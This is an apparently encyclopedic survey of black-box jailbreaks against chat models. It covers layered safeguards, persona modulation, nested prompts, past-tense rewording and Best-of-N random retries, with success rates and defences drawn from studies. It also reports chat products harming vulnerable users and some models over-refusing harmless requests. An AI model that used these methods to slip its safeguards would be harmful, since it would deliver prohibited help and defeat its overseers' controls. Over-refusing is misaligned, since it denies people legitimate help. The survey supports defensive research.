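# Persona, nested-prompt and other black-box jailbreaks of chat models, and what they imply for user-facing controls

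## How chat products refuse requests, and what a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a chat model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions, but jailbreaking a chat model usually takes no programming. The user types into the ordinary chat box, and the model answers a request it would have refused if the user had made it plainly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released that September, calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". Companies therefore put other protections around the model, and much of the argument about jailbreaks is about how far each layer of protection can be relied on.

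### The model and its training

A chat model is a large language model behind a conversational interface. The language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words so far. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) traces the difficulty of refusal to the training text, which comes largely from the internet and includes some malicious code and instructions for crimes. Companies filter that text, but the model learns from whatever gets through. Later safety training suppresses the harmful knowledge without removing it, and a jailbreak gives access to it.

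Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI pioneered, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate as helpful and harmless. Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, has the model criticise its own drafts against a written list of principles, so people need not rate every example. Developers now also train on attacks. OpenAI, for example, uses other models to write jailbreaks and trains its new models to withstand them. All these methods produce a tendency to refuse, spread across the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), rather than a rule that an engineer could look up. This tendency can be strong for one phrasing of a request and weak for another.

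Developers do not always want a chat model to refuse outright. Anthropic did not want its Claude models simply to shut down conversations about self-harm, so it consulted ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the company that runs the product. A homework service might use one to keep the model to schoolwork. Developers train their models to prioritize these instructions over the user's, and OpenAI (2025) lists this "instruction hierarchy" among its training methods. But the model processes the system prompt as text, along with everything else, so the prompt's priority depends on that training.

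### One request, from account to log

Suppose a user asks a chat product for help with a virus experiment. Whether the product refuses can depend partly on what the company already knows about the account. OpenAI applies different rules if it knows or predicts that the user is under 18. It also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and a looser one to vetted biology organisations.

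The next control is a classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests or answers. Fortune (2025) compared classifiers to extra security gates that stop malicious prompts before they reach the main model, but classifiers now check the model's answers too. OpenAI scans every conversation in two tiers. A fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, one for each type of harm, and they can trigger actions other than blocking. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the product can immediately add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer.

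The model then refuses, answers, or answers in part. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until another check clears or blocks it.

The last stage happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account, which reveals harmful conduct that looks harmless one message at a time. Anthropic may then warn or ban the account.

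Most of this path consists of user-facing controls, meaning protections in the product around the model that act on requests, answers or accounts. These include the account checks, the classifiers and the penalties that follow a review of logs. Refusal training and the tendency to obey the system prompt are part of the model, although the prompt's wording is part of the product. Protection for teenagers involves both, since estimating a user's age is a user-facing control and OpenAI trains the model to decline romantic roleplay with a 15-year-old.

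A jailbreak statistic may cover only one of these layers. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores, for example, come from the main model with its production safeguards switched off. Outside companies that build on a model have to supply much of the product layer themselves. Anthropic suggests on a help page that they require accounts, pass on scrambled user IDs, slow down or suspend repeat offenders, and add their own filters. These are only suggestions, so two products that run the same model can differ a great deal in what they stop.

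### What counts as a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic define "jailbreak" differently. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that aim to get around refusal training and obtain harmful help. Anthropic's 2026 draft framework for grading jailbreak severity defines them as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which include classifiers. If a prompt gets past the model's refusal training but a classifier blocks the answer, the jailbreak has succeeded under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

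The gap has caused public disputes. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards. That same month the security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), objected to calling certain other prompts a bypass, but for a different reason. She argued that they were requests to find and fix bugs, and that a model that could not answer them would be worse at defensive work. Both disputes depend on what the safeguards were meant to prevent, which readers cannot determine from a transcript alone.

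A model that gets a date wrong has not been jailbroken, because nobody bypassed a control. The same is true of a model that answers a prohibited question simply because someone asked. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) put 160 forbidden questions to a set of models without any attack, and Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, gave answers that counted as successes 39% of the time. Adding three jailbreak prompts that had been popular online reduced the rate to between 0 and 2%, presumably because the model had come to recognise them. Those models are now old, but an attack's success rate still means little unless one knows how often the model answers the same questions without the attack.

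Prompt injection is the term people most often confuse with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined it, distinguishes the two. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition, in which prompt injection attacks an application by mixing untrusted text into the developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. The typical prompt injection today is an instruction hidden in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working. The user is the victim of that attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Usage still varies, however. OpenAI calls the hidden kind "indirect" and also counts "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the system prompt, much as in a jailbreak.

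If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can retrain or edit them until the model no longer refuses requests. Some researchers also call this jailbreaking, but it doesn't require a clever prompt, and a chat product's filters and age checks can't prevent it because the altered model runs on the attacker's own machine.

### Access, and the form of the prompt

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker can see. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, which is all a customer has. A white-box attack also uses the weights and internal signals. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025; last extended in May 2026), a survey of 272 studies, adds a gray-box category for attackers who get limited extra signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. OpenAI uses "grey-box" more loosely, for outside testers who learn which stage of the safeguards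 blocked them. Of the 17 attacks Chu and colleagues collected, 12 needed only black-box access.

Some jailbreaks are readable sentences that a person could have written, while others contain strings that look like gibberish. A program finds these strings by using the model's internal signals to search for text that makes a refusal less likely. This search usually requires white-box access, but an attacker can run it on an open model and then try the resulting string on a closed one, so an attack on a black-box model may still depend on white-box access to another model. Some defences look for such strings because they are statistically unlike text that people write.

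### How researchers count

A query is one prompt that the target model receives and answers. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate is $n/m$, where $m$ is the number of test requests and $n$ is the number for which the attack worked.

The formula leaves out the number of attempts. In *JailbreakRadar*, one attack, which changes the settings by which the model picks its words, got 50 answers to each question and counted as a success if any of them was harmful. Other methods revise a prompt many times before their final score. Researchers also define "steps" differently, some as rounds of computation and others as queries to the target, so Chu and colleagues had to set a common unit before comparing methods. Hong and colleagues treat every success rate as a joint property of the model, the attack, the defence,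 the sample of requests and the judge, so changing any one of these may change the rate. They also found that a low rate sometimes reflected the model's inability to carry out the disguised request rather than its safety.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers worry about these most. OpenAI thinks any model built on deep learning will probably have some, and it aims to make them difficult to find. A narrow jailbreak works on only one request or a few. The difference can matter politically. When a reported jailbreak of an Anthropic model drew a response from the US government in June 2026, the company described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

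### Four families, and the attempts to sort them

Four families of readable black-box attack recur in the literature. Persona modulation steers the model into playing a character that would comply with a request the model would otherwise refuse. A nested prompt places the refused request inside another task or scene. A simple rewrite changes the wording, spelling, tense or language of a request but keeps its meaning. Iterative refinement repeatedly revises a prompt based on the model's earlier answers. The families overlap, because a character generally comes with a scene and refinement can produce any kind of prompt.

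Published taxonomies classify jailbreaks in other ways. Chu and colleagues sort attacks into six categories by whether they change the question and how they produce the new prompt. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on a model in use, and black-box from white-box attacks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) bases its terminology on the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Chu and colleagues therefore class a persona prompt copied from a website as "human-based", because people wrote it, while Hong and colleagues treat susceptibility to role-play as a flaw in the model that the prompt exploits.

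Hong and colleagues handle the overlap by giving each method every label that fits. This is the more honest choice, but it makes the categories harder to rank. In their tests, leaving out a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another, and that alone is reason to be suspicious of claims that one category outperforms another.

### Who is typing

People with very different purposes can write identical requests, and a classifier that has only the text cannot distinguish between them. In security testing, Anthropic says, the difference between legitimate and harmful work is the context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

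Some users intend harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI works on the assumption that such a person would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, one bad answer matters less than sustained help, and refusals, blocks and bans are worth having even if each sometimes fails. Other users are curious whether the trick works and may never use the answer, but if they post the technique, people who intend harm can use it.

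A young or distressed user may not think of the conversation as an attempt to get around safeguards, and banning the account would do little to help them. OpenAI observes that in difficult conversations about self-harm, the danger typically emerges from the whole exchange rather than from a single message. Its rules for under-18s are stricter on eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance, among other things, and its models should encourage a struggling teenager to turn to parents or other trusted people.

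Safeguards also wrongly block some legitimate users, an error called a false positive. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless security requests to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Its biology safeguards also switched some people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut such switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A few weeks later, OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

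## Persona modulation

Chat models readily play characters, usually for harmless purposes. A user can ask a model to explain tax law as a pirate, or to act as a waiter for Spanish practice. Persona modulation uses the same ability to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The pirate example doesn't count, because the model would have explained tax law without the persona.

### Ordinary characters and hard cases

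A company's brand character is also a persona. The company writes it into the system prompt, perhaps with a name and a tone of voice, and expects the model's safety training to keep working. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its rule that the model must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. Persona modulation only works if the character's rules override rules like this one.

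Custom instructions, where users tell a product how to treat them, mostly describe the user. Facts about the user tend to make models more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with a short biography of the user, which in some runs included a mental health condition. Most models refused more harmful tasks, but several also refused more harmless ones. When the test included a jailbreak prompt, the biography helped with some models and had no effect on others. Users can also enter a character for the model to play in custom instructions, so the distinction between describing the user and giving the model a persona depends on what the text does rather than where it is entered.

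Fiction is a harder case. A model will normally write a scene in which a villain threatens a hostage, so a novelist who asks for one has no refusal to get around. But if the villain also explains how to make a poison in enough detail to follow, the instructions are just as usable in dialogue as anywhere else, even though the novelist may have meant no harm. A workable test is whether the model would have supplied the same passage without the story.

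Someone preparing to confront a cruel parent might ask the model to play that parent. This fits the definition of persona modulation, since a model might well decline a plain request to belittle the user. It is not a jailbreak, however, because no safeguard is meant to stop people from choosing to rehearse a conversation.

Companion characters fit the definition worst, because the character is the product and the user may never ask for anything the model would refuse. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes a prompt in which a user declares possessive attachment to an AI persona. Without being tricked, Grok 4.1 Fast, a general chat model from xAI, replied as a devoted lover and made no attempt to redirect the user. It failed 33.1% of the benchmark's prompts.

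### The 2023 experiment

The best-known measurement of persona modulation as an attack is *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., November 2023). It tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B, all of which developers have long since replaced.

The researchers listed 43 categories of content that providers prohibited, from promoting xenophobia to spreading malware. GPT-4, acting as the attackers' assistant, wrote one test question for each category, five characters who would answer it, and three prompts for each character. The researchers ran each prompt three times on each target model, which gave 45 answers per category and 1,935 in total for each model. For comparison, they also asked each model each question 20 times without a persona. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

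| Model | Harmful answers, no persona | Harmful answers, with persona | Where the persona went |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | System prompt |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | User's message |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | System prompt |

These are the figures in the paper's own table. One passage of its text swaps Claude 2 and Vicuna.

The attack produced the 45 answers for a category in under ten minutes and for less than $3. The researchers estimate that a person working by hand needed one to four hours for a successful attack, and a person correcting the assistant's drafts needed 10 to 30 minutes. Human correction also produced more harmful material, including instructions for making drugs, but the paper shows this only through chosen examples and gives no success rate.

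The paper's headline figure, a 185-fold increase in GPT-4's rate of harmful answers, is unreliable because it rests on a tiny baseline. Without a persona, only two of GPT-4's 860 answers (0.23%) were judged harmful, and one more would have cut the multiple by about a third. The 42.48% rate with a persona is much more reliable and, if anything, too low. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, 91% of those the judge had flagged were harmful, but the judge had missed about a third of the harmful ones. If those error rates hold for GPT-4's answers, the true rate is nearer 59%.

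The percentages are also shares of answers, whereas an attack success rate is a share of requests. With 45 attempts at each request, GPT-4 gave at least one answer flagged as harmful for 37 of the 43 requests (86%), and Claude 2 did so for 42 of the 43. The same data therefore gives GPT-4 a rate of 42% when counting answers and 86% when counting requests.

A more serious weakness is that many of the test questions were mild, because GPT-4 wrote them and its safeguards kept it from writing openly harmful requests. For example, the question meant to test advocacy of genocide asked for the model's thoughts on population control, a mismatch that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A model with no persona can answer that question harmlessly, so it has no need to refuse. For categories like this, the experiment measured how far a persona changes the slant of an answer, not how often it overcomes a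 refusal.

This also affects what kind of harm the judge found. The paper singles out xenophobia (96.30% averaged over the three models), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%) as the most vulnerable categories. A model given a bigoted character and asked about society will produce bigotry, which is unpleasant and could be useful to a propagandist at scale, but is not technical help. Malware averaged 10.37% and theft 2.96%, though encouraging tax evasion reached 67.41% and advice on illegal activities 62.22%. Still, much of the measured harm was expressed opinion, so the 42% is not the chance of getting dangerous instructions.

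The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers left optional moderation filters off, so the results apply to the models alone, not to a full product. For GPT-4 and Vicuna, they also put the persona in the system prompt, which ordinary chat users do not control. Claude 2 had no system prompt at the time, so they put the persona in the user's message, and Claude 2 had the highest rate of the three. A result from one model isn't enough to tell how much placement matters, but it shows that the attack could work without the system prompt.

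The researchers argued that a persona is more useful to an attacker than a trick that yields one answer, because the model can stay in character through a multi-step task. They scored only the first answer, so the main figures don't measure that advantage and may understate the attack's usefulness.

### Characters in later models

More recent studies mostly use characters that nobody designed as attacks. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight familiar fictional roles such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. They tested the models at ten points in conversations of more than 100 rounds. At the start, a model in character answered more unsafe requests and refused more harmless ones than the same model without a character. So the character made the model worse at telling the two kinds of request apart,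 rather than just more permissive.

As the conversations went on, the models drifted out of character and back towards their default behaviour, and they again refused unsafe requests more often. In conversations about the character itself, they also refused harmless requests even more often. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch from a television series, at first helped with a question about staging a massacre for a TV show but refused it after 102 rounds. The gap between playing a role and not playing one was smaller in larger models, but still significant in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The conversations were synthetic, and almost no real ones last 100 rounds, so the early results matter more for ordinary use.

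Even a bland role can reduce refusals. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on models, found that each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. It could not establish whether the personas' traits caused the drop or whether any assigned role would have done the same.

Other personas make models refuse more often, sometimes for bad reasons. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 small and medium-sized open models personas such as a Black person, a Muslim or a woman, then asked them to do harmless classification tasks. On the most sensitive task, rating how offensive a text was, personas raised several models' refusal rates by 12 to 17 percentage points. Across models and tasks, the average refusal rate was 14.67% for a Black persona and 4.24% for an able-bodied one.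 The choice of model mattered far more. On the offensiveness task with personas, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, which shrinks as models become more capable. In Google's Gemma family, however, the second generation refused more than the first.

A persona can either increase or decrease refusals, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) finds a link between persona and refusal in the models' internal activity.

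### Using a persona as a defence

A more careful persona may strengthen refusals, just as other personas can weaken them. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested a "Safety Monitor" persona, which raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A very short version of the persona achieved about half the gain. Models trained to give the system prompt more weight, such as Llama, benefited more when the persona was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

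That is a real improvement for a paragraph of text, but the model still did not refuse 29% of the attacks. Hu and colleagues go too far in calling persona prompting the most effective way to manage jailbreaks, since they did not compare it with classifiers or other controls in a product. Long expert personas also reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 71.6% to 66.3%. The researchers responded by training a switch into the model that brings in a persona only for requests where it helps.

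The defence failed on two models trained to reason by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek's R1. Neither model refused any request, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues think this is because the imitation data contained no safety examples and training on it had removed the original models' refusal behaviour, which left the persona nothing to strengthen.

Training a model on a safe role avoids dependence on the prompt. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026), Pang, Hao and colleagues had a language model invent an honest, kind and upright person, answer personality questionnaires and a survey of social values as that person, and rewrite many of the questions as everyday situations. They added 240 refusals of harmful requests in the same voice and trained small models on the whole set. They trained comparison models on ordinary chat examples and generic refusals of the same 240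 requests, in a set of almost exactly the same length.

On base models, which have had no chat or safety training, training on the safe role mostly worked better than ordinary training. The average attack success rate was 1.76% after safe-role training and 7.68% after ordinary training for Gemma 2 2B, and 8.69% and 15.31% for Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage was smaller for a third model and absent for Qwen2.5 3B. It was larger when the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with an agreement, which an ordinary chat box doesn't allow. Under that attack, Gemma's rate was 65.12% after ordinary training and 23.28% after safe-role training. This supports the idea behind the method, that refusal training often teaches a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

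The results are much weaker for models that already had safety training, which are the ones people chat with. Ordinary refusal training reduced Qwen3 4B's rate from 7.50% to 0.90%, while the safe role reduced it only to 3.53%. On the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B, the two methods performed nearly equally, and the safe role left the model more vulnerable to the forced opening than it had been before any extra training. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The method looks promising for building refusals into a new model, but there is little evidence yet that it would improve one that already has safety training.

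### Products that let users create characters

Character platforms give users control similar to the system-prompt access that Shah and colleagues used for persona modulation. On Character.AI, which hosts more than 10 million characters, a user fills in a name, a description, a definition and a greeting, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) explains that these fields act as prompts to the underlying model. Shah and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant here than to someone typing into a plain chat box. Creators can also publish their characters, so the person talking to one may have had no part in writing it.

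Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions from a safety benchmark to characters on 16 platforms, without using a jailbreak technique. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. Few of the safe answers were refusals. Characters meant for all audiences still failed 46% of the questions about adult content.

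Some of this is ordinary fiction, since an automatic judge may mark a villain's speech as unsafe when a reader would call it dialogue. Wei and colleagues accept that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth, but they were more worried that criminal characters also gave advice on real fraud and other crimes. Villains, members of criminal groups and sex workers had unsafe rates more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average, while characters with conventional professions and authority figures were safer than average. On half the platforms, popular characters were significantly less safe than randomly chosen ones, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them unchanged.

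Using such features, the researchers trained a model to identify the less safe characters. Its F1 score, which combines the share of those characters it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.81 out of 1. A platform could use such a tool to warn users or check characters before publication, but relying on it alone would be a mistake. Parents and experts consulted for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) judged a role-play first by who the character was, but they also warned of hidden risks in characters that seemed friendly.

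*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media regulator and the safety organisation FAR.AI, simulated people in suicidal crisis talking to chat products for 20 turns. It counted the conversations in which the product behaved harmfully at least five times. Among three Character.AI characters running on the same default model, the bully reached that threshold in 86.7% of conversations, the best friend in 85.0% and the therapist in 92.5%, so a safety check that relied on the characters' labels would have passed the therapist even though it did worst.

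A character's warmth can itself be harmful. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), 35.7% of Character.AI's responses to simulated users were harmful. The rate rose to 60.3% when a user expressed a risky intention and the character supported and mirrored it. A tool trained to detect unsafe characters from their answers to single prohibited questions could easily miss this kind of harm.

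In both comparisons, the product made more difference than the character. The three characters in Liao and colleagues' study differed by less than eight points. Across products, scores ranged from 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 92.5% for the therapist, and Grok 4.3 scored 82.5% with no special character. Neither study can separate the effect of the underlying model from that of the instructions and filters around it, because the researchers had access only to the finished products. Still, removing a platform's villain characters and changing nothing else would probably not make it much safer.

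It would also need to watch the conversations. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) tested 20 language models as monitors on 2,123 real conversations with the companion app Replika. The models could be effective at catching explicit harm but were limited at catching implicit harm, which makes up much of the damage an agreeable companion does. Since November 2025, Character.AI has taken the blunter approach of barring under-18s from open-ended chats with characters, though *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that signing up with a false age is easy.

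## Nested prompts and simple rewrites

Persona modulation changes who the model pretends to be. Other jailbreaks change the request instead. A simple rewrite changes only how the request is written, while a nested prompt makes the request part of a different task. For example, someone who wants a cake recipe can rewrite the request in Spanish, or nest it by asking for a scene in a play where a baker teaches an apprentice to make the cake.

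The play is a nested task rather than a persona, even though it has a baker in it, because the model writes what the baker says to the apprentice. In persona modulation, the model would answer the user as the baker. A prompt can also combine the two. If the model plays a famous novelist who writes a chapter in which the baker gives a lesson, the novelist is a persona and the chapter is a nested task. The persona added nothing if the model would have written the same chapter without it. Often both contribute, and then the choice of label doesn't matter much.

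### What nesting adds to a rewrite

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods in a system called ReNeLLM. A language model rewrote each harmful request, an automatic check confirmed that the harmful meaning had survived, and the program placed the result inside an ordinary-looking task. The researchers used 520 requests and five models, all long since replaced. They developed the prompts against Claude 2 and then tried them on the other four models, with GPT-4 judging the answers. They also tested the parts of the system separately.

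| Model | Plain request | Rewriting alone | Nesting alone | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92% | 0.96% | 95.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.38% | 0.96% | 14.8% | 58.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 0.19% | 62.3% | 90.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.19% | 1.54% | 11.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0.19% | 0.58% | 51.2% |

The rewriting column gives the better of two kinds of rewrite, and the nesting column covers a single kind of task. Rewriting alone did no better than asking plainly. Nesting alone almost always worked on GPT-3.5 but almost never on Llama 2. Yet Llama 2 answered about half the requests that were both rewritten and nested, so a model's resistance to each method alone poorly predicted its resistance to the combination. The comparison somewhat favors the full system, ReNeLLM, because it could discard a version that failed against Claude 2 and try another.

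Changing the judge raised or lowered these figures by around ten points. A simple keyword check gave 71.6% for GPT-4 and 60.0% for Claude 2. The number of attempts mattered more, since every model exceeded 95% when a request counted as answered if any of six candidate prompts worked.

These prompts succeeded more often on GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant 1 than on Claude 2, the model they were built to beat. That suggests a weakness the models shared rather than a quirk of one company's training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compared 13 attacks and found weaker transfer. ReNeLLM prompts developed on one model succeeded about 32% of the time on three others, less than half their success rate on the original.

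Nesting can also go several layers deep. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) placed requests in scenes within scenes, on the theory that an elaborate fiction makes a model less likely to detect what it is being asked to do. The idea comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an authority told them to. The analogy is loose, but the results don't depend on it.

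Li and colleagues sent each model one prompt per request, built on a fixed pattern, and had GPT-4 score how harmful the answers were. The scores were 71.2% for the open model Vicuna, 46.4% for GPT-4o, 42.8% for Llama 2 and 41.6% for GPT-4. These are not success rates, since several attacks that seem to have failed completely scored 20% on the same scale. GPT-4's 41.6% is therefore much less alarming than it looks. On a second set of requests, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored below 23%.

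The paper also claims that a model stays compromised after the first attack and then answers plain harmful requests. Its table supports this for only one of five models, Falcon. The other four became much less harmful once the plain requests began, and GPT-4 fell to about 28%.

A later test shows a clearer difference between the two nesting methods. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both on a set of models with 417 harmful requests. DeepInception succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo and 5% on GPT-4o, while ReNeLLM succeeded 90% and 76% of the time, so the depth of the fiction was not what made nesting effective.

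### When a rewrite is enough

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that rewording a harmful request as a question about the past often gets a chat model to answer it. Ding and colleagues' table, published eight months earlier, suggests that rewording alone is ineffective. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times, and counted a success if any version drew a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for plain requests to 88%, and the first version alone worked 57% of the time. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B.

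A follow-up experiment used questions about the future to check whether the past tense itself mattered. The attack success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So rewriting a request in either tense helped against GPT-4o, while Claude was vulnerable mostly to the past tense.

This may not count as a simple rewrite, because it changes the meaning somewhat. A history student might ask what people once did, and a general account would be a good answer. The attack usually worked when generic knowledge was enough, but it was sometimes less effective when the original request was highly specific. Some of the 88% may therefore be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

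The attack's measured success rate depended on the judge. For GPT-4o, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with Llama 3 70B. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 53% and 25%. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an answer counts only if it fully meets the original request. It tested the past-tense study's judging method on 330 answers that people had labelled by this standard, and only 40% of the answers the method flagged as successes met it. The test was hard because the set left out obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and included many kinds of attack, and because the method was run on GPT-4o mini rather than GPT-4. Even so, 88% is probably too high as a measure of how often GPT-4o gave an attacker what the plain request asked for. It is still good evidence that a refusal could depend on the tense of a verb.

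### Random variation and luck

Unlike past-tense rewording, Best-of-N needs no idea about which wording might work. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a program made small random changes to the text of a request, sent it, and repeated this until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit. The researchers tested 159 requests, with a limit of 10,000 attempts for each. People reviewed every answer that an automatic judge flagged, and they counted partial answers as successes.

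With up to 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers asked once, in plain words, the rate was 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. With only 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% to Claude.

Much of this was luck. A successful prompt worked only about one time in five when resent. The random changes did help, though no particular change was essential. After 500 attempts, success rates with random changes were at least 3.5 times those from resending the same words.

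The arithmetic of repetition explains how a model that nearly always refuses can still fail this test. If each attempt has probability $p$ of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $N = 100$, this comes to 63%, so a model that refuses a request 99% of the time can still be more likely than not to answer it at least once in 100 tries.

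Hughes and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict the success rate over a whole set of requests. They fitted

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated for each model. This is a power law, and curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Taken literally, the formula implies that every request gets through eventually.

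*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes this. It found that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent speed-up after many attempts could come from the limited size of the test sets. Some requests are much harder to get through than others, and averaging over such a mixture is known to produce curves close to a power law. The curve may therefore reflect the mix of requests more than any property of the model. Forecasting a little beyond the data seems reasonable, but the curve does not show that a patient enough attacker can eventually get every request through.

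### Fixes and what they cost

The easiest fix is to add an instruction. When Ding and colleagues told the models to be both safe and useful, ReNeLLM still succeeded 48.4% of the time on GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 to put safety first cut this to 4.9%, and telling it to examine the request as well cut it to 1.6%. GPT-3.5 needed the instruction to examine the request, and without it the attack still succeeded 82.1% of the time.

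Those are very good numbers for a few sentences of text, but the paper's main results don't include how many harmless requests the same instructions would have blocked. This is a concern because one of the two prompt-based defences Li and colleagues tried against DeepInception made models refuse ordinary requests for stories. Both defences lowered the scores of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 2 to about 20%, apparently the bottom of the scale, but neither helped GPT-3.5.

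Retraining the model has a different weakness. When Ding and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to refuse requests nested in one kind of task, the model learned to recognise a format. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on a similar kind of task, but was still 88.1% on a less similar one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had more success defending against past-tense rewrites. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 others. They also measured how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

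| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training carried over to new topics, but it does not protect a model against new ways of rewording a request. Eliminating the attack also made the model refuse about a fifth of the harmless requests. These were deliberately borderline, so it would refuse fewer in everyday conversation. The 2% mixture looks like the better compromise, and the researchers expected more data to improve it.

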